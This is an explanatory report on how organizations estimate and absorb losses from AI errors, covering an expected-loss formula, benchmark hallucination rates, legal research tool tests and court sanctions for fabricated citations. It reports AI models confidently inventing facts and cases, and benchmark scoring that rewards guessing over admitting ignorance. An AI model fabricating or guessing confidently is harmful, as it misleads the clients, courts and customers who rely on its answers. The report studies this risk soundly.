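# How organizations price and absorb the risk of AI errors in legal work, software and customer service

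## What the exposure consists of

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a report on the country's welfare compliance system. The report contained invented citations and other errors that came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025).

Deloitte maintained that its main findings still held, which may well be true, but it paid anyway. Many organizations now run the same kind of risk. They use AI models for legal research, programming and customer service because the models are fast and cheap, even though they know that a model will sometimes state false things because it generates likely text without confirming each fact. *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (EliteContentMarketer, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that 74% of organizations regarded inaccuracy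 as a relevant AI risk in 2025, up from 60% a year earlier. It is harder to estimate a firm's exposure, which is the money it stands to lose through such errors. The firm needs to know how much work the AI does, how often that work is wrong, how many of the mistakes get past its checks and what those mistakes cost.

### Building on a component that is sometimes wrong

An AI model's error rate is above zero and varies with the task, the wording of the request, the documents the model can consult and the version in use. A published rate is therefore less useful to a buyer than the failure rate of a bearing, which a manufacturer can measure by testing thousands of identical bearings under the same load. When OpenAI published results in August 2026 for prompts it had picked for their difficulty, it warned that the values "do not reflect production prevalence", as EliteContentMarketer reports.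 A firm that reads a published rate of 3% might see 0.5% or 10% in its own work. High volume makes some loss almost certain, because even one error in a thousand means about 100 errors a year at 100,000 outputs.

Some of those errors are fabrications, also called hallucinations, meaning content that an AI system invents and presents as fact, such as a court case, a software package or a refund policy. Others are more ordinary, such as skipping a clause in a real contract or applying last year's price list. The term "hallucination" is sometimes used more broadly. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, applies it to an episode in February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. The commentary counts this as a hallucination because the falsehood came from a probabilistic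 system with no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive. Under the narrower definition, it was an error but not a fabrication, because the joke already existed.

The difference between an invented court case and a real one that the model describes wrongly matters mostly to whoever checks the work. They can catch an invented case by looking it up, but they have to read the judgment to notice a wrong description. A firm that counts only fabrications will therefore understate how often its AI is wrong.

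A conventional software bug is usually repeatable. The same input gives the same bad result, so a programmer can find the faulty line, and the repair holds. A language model may answer a question correctly and then get a slight rewording of it wrong, and there is no faulty line to find. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) compares models with the older layers of software. Someone who writes JavaScript doesn't need to know the machine instructions underneath, because each layer specifies what goes in and what comes out. A chat window hides even more machinery, but it specifies only the form of the answer and doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. The paper concludes that the difficulty has moved from the user to the user's organization, which has to supply data pipelines, compliance rules and specialists. The argument is conceptual and relies on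 company cases, so it gives no error rates, but it explains why the subscription price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the cost of relying on it.

Businesses have long used software that makes errors. Banks, for example, use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default, and some of those predictions are wrong every day. But each model does one job, and the bank can measure its error rate by comparing its past predictions with actual defaults. A general-purpose model may do many jobs, such as summarizing meetings and drafting contracts. Each job has its own error rate, and for many of them nobody keeps a record of the right answers.

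A human employee is in some ways the closer comparison, since nobody knows an employee's exact error rate and firms have always managed that risk with supervision and second signatures. The big difference is that a single AI model can handle the work of many employees. According to Hasan and colleagues, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its customer-service bot handled 2.3 million chats in one month of early 2024, the workload of 700 agents. Those agents would make different mistakes, but a model with a wrong version of the refund policy can repeat it to every customer who asks until somebody notices. An unsure employee also tends to hesitate or ask a colleague, whereas a model's fabricated answer can read as smoothly as a correct one.

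The right baseline for AI errors is the errors people would have made doing the same work, not zero. A firm that replaces staff who erred in 3% of cases with an AI that errs in 2% has reduced its exposure, provided the AI's errors are no harder to catch and no more expensive.

### Provider, vendor and deployer

An error usually passes through more than one company before it harms someone. The provider makes the underlying AI model, a vendor builds a product on that model and sells it, and the deployer uses the AI system in its own work or with its customers. In the Australian case, OpenAI was the provider, Deloitte was the deployer, and the government was the client that received the bad citations. When a law firm subscribes to an AI research tool, the tool's maker is the vendor. A bank that builds an internal assistant directly on a provider's model has no vendor.

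The companies along this chain know different parts of the risk. The provider has test results for the model but seldom knows what a particular law firm does with the answers. The deployer knows what a mistake would cost and how carefully its staff read the answers, but may not know which version of which model its purchased product uses. Because the client has a contract with the deployer, the loss tends to appear there first, as it did when Deloitte gave the refund.

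### The expected loss

A firm can put these pieces together in one line:

**Expected loss = number of outputs × p × (1 − d) × L**

The number of outputs is how many pieces of work the AI produces in a year, such as answers to customers or draft memos. The error rate, p, is the share of those outputs that contain a material error before anyone checks them. Trivial errors, such as a stray comma, don't count. Both terms have to use the same unit. According to EliteContentMarketer, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking without web access made a factual error in 3.1% of its individual claims but in 10.9% of its responses, because one response contains many claims. A firm that multiplied its number of responses by the per-claim rate would underestimate the number of responses with errors by a factor of about 3.5.

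The catch rate, d, is the share of errors that checking finds before they do harm, so (1 − d) is the share that escapes to a court, a customer or a running system. Severity, L, is the average loss from an escaped error, including losses beyond any direct payment. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the award was only CAD 812.02. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* lists the airline's other losses as legal fees, bad press and lost goodwill. The law firm also points to the staff time spent finding and fixing errors, which organizations rarely record as a cost of AI.

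If a firm's AI produces 100,000 outputs a year and 2% contain a material error, 2,000 outputs are faulty. If checking catches 90% of them, 200 are missed. At an average of $300 each, the missed errors cost $60,000 a year.

The result moves in proportion to p, so a firm that can say only that its error rate lies between 1% and 5% has an expected loss somewhere between $30,000 and $150,000. The catch rate is more treacherous. A drop from 90% to 80% sounds slight, but it doubles the escaped errors to 400 and the loss to $120,000. A firm that has tested its model with great care and merely guessed how attentive its reviewers are on a Friday afternoon may have measured the wrong thing. (The $60,000 also leaves out the reviewers' wages, and checking is worth buying only while it prevents more loss than it costs.)

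Another limit is that L counts only the firm's own losses. If a chatbot wrongly denies refunds and most of the customers never complain, the errors cost the firm almost nothing, although the customers lose money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a larger argument on this kind of gap. It argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. More and more work therefore falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. A firm in that zone can find it rational to deploy unchecked output, because it keeps the savings while others bear part of the damage. The model is theoretical and does not show how large the effect is today, but it gives a reason to expect that even a firm's honest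 estimate will be lower than the total harm.

### Why the average misleads

Firms with the same expected loss of $60,000 a year can have very different actual losses. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 escaped errors cost $100, and the remaining one costs $2 million because it loses a lawsuit or destroys a customer's data. The average is about $300 per error. With 200 escaped errors a year, the firm should expect a $2 million error about once in 50 years. It would lose around $20,000 in each year without one and about $2.02 million in a year with one, so no year's loss would be close to $60,000.

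That rare loss, far larger than the average one, is the tail loss, and a firm's own records are a poor guide to it. In this example, roughly nine firms in ten would have no tail loss in their first five years. Each would conclude from its 1,000 escaped errors that L is $100, when the correct figure is three times that. Even knowing the correct average would not protect a company with $500,000 in the bank, because a single tail loss would bankrupt it.

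The example also treats errors as independent. If they were, the yearly count of escaped errors would stay between about 170 and 230 in 19 years out of 20, and the firm could budget for it. But an update that spoils one type of answer can produce thousands of copies of the same mistake in a week, and other companies that use the same model may be hit at the same time. Losses that strike many firms at once from a shared cause are called correlated losses. They particularly worry insurers, who depend on their customers not all claiming together.

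### What a firm can do about it

A firm can reduce the risk, shift it to someone else, keep it, or decline the use altogether. Most end up with a mixture.

Reducing the exposure means changing a term in the formula. A narrower task or better source documents may lower p, and checking raises d. Limiting severity gets less attention than it should. If a chatbot can issue refunds only up to $50, it can't give away $5,000 in a single conversation, however wrong its answer. Shifting the exposure means another party agrees to pay some of the loss, through a contract, a price or an insurance policy. This doesn't prevent errors by itself, but it can help if the party that now pays is also the one best able to fix the cause.

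The firm keeps whatever risk remains. Some firms do this deliberately and set money aside, while others do it by default because nobody considered the risk when they bought the tool.

Declining to use AI for a task reduces the number of outputs to zero but gives up the benefit. It is also harder to enforce than it looks. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025 for *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* and found that 32% of the companies prohibited employees from building their own AI agents with simple tools. Of the companies with such a ban, 12% admitted that they could not see clearly what their employees were doing, so they may still be exposed to the risk despite the ban.

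### What is known about total losses

The EY survey is also the most detailed public source on what AI risks have cost companies. Its respondents came from 21 countries and from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Of these companies, 99% had lost money to AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY put the average loss at $4.4 million and the total for the sample at $4.3 billion. For a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, the average loss would be less than half a percent of a year's revenue.

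The risks that companies most often named were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) also lists flawed outputs among the frequent causes, so fabrications probably account for some of the $4.3 billion, but the published figures don't show how much. The total covers only the companies in the sample, all of them large, and rests on what executives reported about their own firms. EY also sells advice on managing AI risk. The survey is decent evidence that losses are common among big companies, but weak evidence of how large those losses are.

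A much larger and more widely circulated figure is $67.4 billion in worldwide business losses from AI hallucinations in 2024. *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 2025) attributes it to "recent comprehensive studies" and, by the end of the essay, calls it "documented losses", but the only source it cites for the figure is a statistics page by the website AllAboutAI. *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year*, by Four Dots, a marketing agency that sells a product for catching such errors, credits the same page. In August 2026, the accountancy magazine AB still repeated the figure in *AI content review is crucial*, rounding it to $67 billion and crediting "multiple studies".

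As far as the citations lead, the several studies all trace back to one web page. None of the three publications describes a survey or a sample, defines what counted as a loss, or explains how the losses were added up. A real calculation may exist, but until someone produces it, a firm or an insurer has no reason to use the $67.4 billion figure in any estimate.

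## Estimating how often the AI is wrong

A firm can estimate the error rate, p, from published tests or from its own work. A published rate for one job is a poor predictor of the rate for another, partly because of what causes models to fabricate.

### Why models fabricate

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this behavior to the two stages of a model's training.

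In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has learned them seldom misspells a word. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so the model can learn it only if the date appears often enough in the text. Otherwise, the model has learned only that the answer should look like a date.

Kalai and colleagues compare how often a language model generates errors with how often it fails a yes/no test, in which it must sort valid statements from an equal number of random errors. Any language model can take this test, because one can count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a statement a high enough probability. They prove that the share of errors among the statements a model generates is at least about twice its share of mistakes on the test, minus some terms that are usually small. A model that can't tell true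 birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the theory predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen before. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many more are probably missing from it.

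This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, but it doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program with a table of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. But pretraining rewards imitating human writing, which such a program would do poorly.

Companies could train a model to admit ignorance in the second stage, post-training, and to some extent they do. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose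 ratings steer post-training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the test's instructions, award one point for a correct answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 0.9.

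The pretraining argument is a theorem about a simplified setting. The evidence about scoring is weaker, because a count of benchmarks can't show how much fabrication would disappear if the scoring changed. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has its own interest in how people score models.) Still, the theory predicts that fabrication should be worst for rare facts, which matters to a buyer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that don't exist, describes this as a well-established finding and singles out law and healthcare as fields full of rare, specialized terms. A law firm that asks about obscure local ordinances should expect a higher p than one that asks about famous Supreme Court cases, even with the same model.

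### Reading a published rate

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and guessing. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model gets 3,000 questions, one attempt at each and no tools such as web search.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

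None of these is the share of answers that were wrong. The rate leaves out every question the model got right. It divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. To get the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, one has to multiply the rate by the share it failed to get right. A model that gets 60% right and has a rate of 59% is wrong on 0.40 × 0.59, or 23.6%, of all questions. (GPT-6.2 Astra's own share should be a little lower, because only Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on accuracy.)

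The test also has a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and doesn't count refusals. The entries marked "about" in this table are calculated from the net score and one other figure. The last column applies the nine-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score, mistake costs 1 | Net score, mistake costs 9 |
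|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and ranks first if a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer gains. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points, Argon ranks first, though it is last on the published score. A firm should use the ratio that fits its own work, which will differ between brainstorming and drafting a court filing. The last column is only a rough guide, because the models weren't told about the nine-point penalty and might have refused to answer more often if they had been.

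A low hallucination rate isn't enough reason to choose a model either, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a firm needs the rate for the setting it buys.

These are also closed-book results on hard questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis made the test harder by removing questions that most models had learned to answer, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

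The measured error rate depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of 50%, while OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that OpenAI changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and back to 4.2% by the following evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is a fair point, but noise of a few points is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. Without it, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2%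 is more than chance.

### A test of legal research tools

Most business products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, so the model doesn't have to answer from memory alone. By early 2024 the big legal publishers were selling research tools of this kind, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

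In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims. The team, from Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that nobody could choose questions because the tools had answered them badly. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted each question into three commercial tools, ran it on GPT-4 for comparison, and graded the answers by hand.

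The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers more than invented sources because an answer can cite a real case and still be wrong. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, LexisNexis's tool offered a real case by another judge. The link to the case worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the advertised sense. Westlaw's tool several times described a court as holding the opposite of what it had held.

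The tools did better than GPT-4, but they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis+ AI's, but mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

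With only 202 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about five points either way for the 17% and six or seven for the 33%. The questions also weren't a random sample of any firm's work. The trick questions don't explain the result, though, since the tools were most accurate on those with false premises. The biggest limitation now is the paper's age, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool before the paper was published, and the underlying models have changed many times since.

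People still cite the figures as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still gives 17–33% as the rate for legal tools with retrieval. It also warns that counts of court cases with invented citations include only the people who got caught, so they can't replace a rate.

Newer tests measure something else. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Models have to produce finished legal documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. A court would judge the work in a similar way. But a task can also fail because something is missing, so the failure rate is not a hallucination rate, and the test covers models rather than the research products that law firms subscribe to. The 2024 study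 is still a reason to be suspicious of those products and a good template for a new test, but its percentages are not a sound basis for a 2026 budget.

### How a firm can measure its own rate

A firm can apply that study's design to its own tasks. It should first write down what counts as a material error, before anyone sees the outputs, because people are tempted to excuse mistakes in a fluent answer. For a customer-service bot, a material error might be any statement that would lead a customer to pay, claim or give up the wrong amount. The definition should cover omissions, since a contract summary that leaves out the termination clause can do as much harm as one that invents a clause. It should also specify the unit being judged, such as one reply or one finished memo.

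The firm then needs a random sample of real tasks from its own records. Staff tend to remember unusual tasks, so their recollections make a poor sample, and a vendor's demonstration set is worse. The model should run as it does in daily use, with the same version, effort setting, instructions and documents. If 5% of the work is high-stakes, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 such tasks, so it makes sense to draw a separate, larger sample of those and report their error rate separately.

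Subject experts should grade the outputs without knowing which tool or version produced them. Even experts disagree on some answers. In the legal study, a fourth grader independently reviewed 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them, which the researchers considered substantial agreement. That much disagreement is tolerable when the error rate is 33%, but lower rates are easier to distort. If the true rate is 2% and a grader wrongly flags another 2% of the outputs, the measured rate will be double the true one. A second expert should therefore check every output that the first one flagged, plus some of those that passed, because graders also miss errors. Using another AI model as the grader is cheaper, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which is the kind of error the firm is trying to count.

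The last step is to work out how far chance could have distorted the result. Suppose the experts find no errors in 300 outputs. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The result is therefore just about compatible with a 1% rate, which would mean 1,000 errors in a year of 100,000 outputs. When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at roughly three divided by the number of outputs checked. By this rule, a firm needs about 3,000 outputs without an error before it can claim a rate below 0.1%.

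If the experts find six errors in 300 outputs, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. For the firm in the earlier example, the expected loss of $60,000 a year could then be anywhere from $21,000 to $129,000. At the same error rate, a sample of 1,200 would give an interval from about 1.3% to 3%, roughly half as wide. But at 20 minutes per output, it would take 400 hours of expert time instead of 100, so a firm might reasonably stop at 300 if even the upper end of the range wouldn't change its plans.

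The formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Three hundred answers about the same ten contracts are closer to ten independent outputs than to 300, because a model that gets one question about a contract wrong will probably get others about it wrong too. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for careless grading or for differences between a sample from January and the work in June.

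### Errors over many steps

AI agents carry out long chains of actions, such as searching a database, editing a file and then sending an email. A popular way to estimate how often they make errors is to multiply the success rates of the individual steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, the probability of getting them all right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 0.82, so almost one task in five would contain an error. At 95% per step, almost two in three would.

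The multiplication is correct if errors are independent and nobody repairs them, but agents repair some of their errors. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, see that a test fails and fix the mistake. If the agent in the example repaired 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps would leave a lasting error, and it would complete 96% of the tasks correctly instead of 82%.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. If an agent misunderstood 1% of its tasks, got every step of those wrong and did the rest perfectly, its error rate per step would be 1%, but it would complete 99% of its tasks without error. If the same number of errors were spread out so that no task contained more than one, it would complete 80% without error. The true figure can lie anywhere between those two, so 82% is near the pessimistic end.

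That doesn't justify optimism about any particular agent. A model that gets a deadline wrong may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own work, and no later step can undo an email to the wrong client. An early error can also spoil all the work that depends on it, which increases the damage even if it doesn't make a first error more likely.

Grading finished tasks is better than multiplying guesses about individual steps. AutomationBench-AA, another test that Artificial Analysis runs, does this with 657 office workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program checks the final state of the accounts, so an agent loses no points for mistakes it corrects, but it gets zero for the whole task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-6 Astra led the test with 69% when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on it in September. A firm can grade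 its own agents the same way, but each trial is then a whole task, so 300 trials take longer to collect.

### When the model changes

An estimate applies only to the model version that the firm tested. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Two months later it rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model was better overall and 20% cheaper. A firm that reused the previous version's rate after each update would have overestimated the rate the first time and underestimated it the second.

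Google's Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than its predecessor, Argon. But it also declined fewer questions, and the share of all questions that it got wrong rose from about 2% to nearly 5%. Carbon could do more harm in an office where employees look up the answer when the model says "I don't know". An update can also increase other types of error, such as omissions. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored two points higher than the previous version on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code, because it left out key facts more often. A firm that checked only for false statements would have missed these omissions.

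A firm can keep its graded tasks and run them again before switching versions, but a small sample can easily miss a change in the error rate. If an update doubled the rate from 2% to 4%, the firm would need about 1,100 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. It can improve its chances by giving both versions the same tasks and looking closely at those where only one failed. It should also add new tasks each time, since the old ones gradually stop resembling its current work. A firm whose vendor replaces the underlying model without notice can't test before the switch. It has to keep sampling on a schedule, perhaps a few dozen outputs a week, and treat a sudden run of errors as a sign that the model may have changed.

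## Estimating the loss in legal work

Courts publish their decisions, so outsiders can see more of the losses from AI errors in law than in most other businesses. When a judge finds an invented case in a brief, the order usually names the lawyer, describes the error and sets the penalty. A law firm can use these orders to estimate part of L, the average loss from an escaped error. Judges don't record the fees a firm wrote off or the clients it lost, so the firm has to estimate those losses itself.

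### Why the signing lawyer is responsible

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies, because a lawyer who never looked up a case has not made a reasonable inquiry into what it holds, whether the citation came from ChatGPT or from a junior colleague. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. The rule also limits sanctions to what is needed to deter a repetition, which is one reason most fines are small.

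The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states follow in some form, applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. Under this advisory opinion, a firm's managers should set clear policies on AI use, and how much checking is necessary depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion gives no number. Each firm therefore has to choose its own catch rate.

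The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) reasoned that existing rules, including Rule 11, already required accurate filings.

Lawyers remain responsible for their filings even when they buy a specialist tool. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defense lawyer drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The judges warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

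The source of an error can still affect the penalty. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists a January 2026 ruling in *Gharavi v. Google* about a citation to a nonexistent case. The lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge found the mistake neither reckless nor in bad faith and denied the request for sanctions.

### The penalties since 2023

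In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to become famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Charlotin notes that he also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

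Two years later, Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment had not stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, she publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in their other pending cases. She did not fine them, so ranking the two cases by dollars would put *Johnson* below *Mata*, even though most lawyers would much rather pay the $5,000 fine in *Mata* than face the sanctions in *Johnson*.

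Appeals courts began to address AI errors seriously in 2026, and their penalties varied widely. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh, a Dallas lawyer, $2,500 for a reply brief with 21 errors. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. If one of those lawyers normally earned $10,000 a month from work in that court, the suspension would cost $60,000, or 24 times the fine.

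Other judges have been gentler. A Seventh Circuit majority reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence" after filings that a dissenting judge said contained an astonishing number of wrong and hallucinated citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with another Seventh Circuit case and found that the courts agreed on the duty to verify but disagreed on how harshly to punish a breach. A judge may also choose an amount for reasons unrelated to the harm. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a Los Angeles fine one cent below the level at which California law requires a notice to the State Bar.

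### How candor changes the penalty

Hersh first denied using AI. She then said she had used it only to clean up her prose and that the false citations came from "publicly available sources", Legal Newsline reported. The court called her responses "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable", according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026), and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The lawyers in *Lnu* filed a motion to correct their brief but didn't admit in it that they had used AI. The Ninth Circuit wrote that disclosing this and apologizing at that point might have earned them a lighter sanction.

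Neither court said how much lighter, so these orders don't show how much candor reduces a sanction. Comparing lawyers who confessed with those who didn't helps little, because they made different errors before different judges. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer who admitted using AI in an appeal of her own discrimination case, paid $1,000, less than half of Hersh's fine. But the Tenth Circuit also referred her to the disciplinary authorities, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports. The lawyer in *Farris* also admitted using AI, and he lost his entire fee.

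The evidence that concealment makes things worse is stronger, because misleading a court is itself an offense. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had discovered his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet about them and then blamed an intern. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two Tennessee lawyers made more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. When the court demanded an explanation, they disputed the clerk's authority to ask for one. In *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, the law firm Dinsmore called the resulting penalties the highest it had seen for this kind of misconduct.

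Some of the harshest outcomes have several causes. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A firm that attributed her suspension to the four fake citations alone would get a badly misleading estimate of the loss from such errors.

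An apology also has to lead to a change in behavior. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer who promised an Alabama court that he would not cite invented precedent again. He did, and the state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026.

The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source. A firm can easily decide in advance who will do that and who will check the rest of the brief, so that a frightened associate doesn't have to improvise an explanation overnight.

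### When the fine is the small part

The largest penalty against a US lawyer in Charlotin's data comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which Joanne Couvrette accused her two brothers of cheating their mother out of an Oregon winery and sought $12 million. Her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

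After the brothers' lawyers pointed out the errors, Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, deleted the fake cases and filed the argument again. He kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. In December 2025 he dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Couvrette can't bring it again. She said she would appeal.

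The penalty totaled $110,204.38. Fines made up $15,500 of it, which matches a rate of $500 for each reference to an invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The other $94,704.38, or 86%, went toward the brothers' legal fees, so a firm that looked only at the fines would have underestimated the penalty by a factor of seven. A lawyer can roughly estimate a fine from the number of errors, but the fee award depends on how long the opponents worked on the false briefs and what their lawyers charge per hour, neither of which the lawyer who made the mistake controls.

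The $110,204.38 in penalties does not include the value of the lost claim. If Couvrette had only a 5% chance of winning $12 million, her claim was worth $600,000 on average, more than five times the penalties. She probably could not recover any of that from her lawyers. The brothers' side said she was probably the one who had used AI to draft the briefs, and the judge held her partly responsible because neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence to the contrary.

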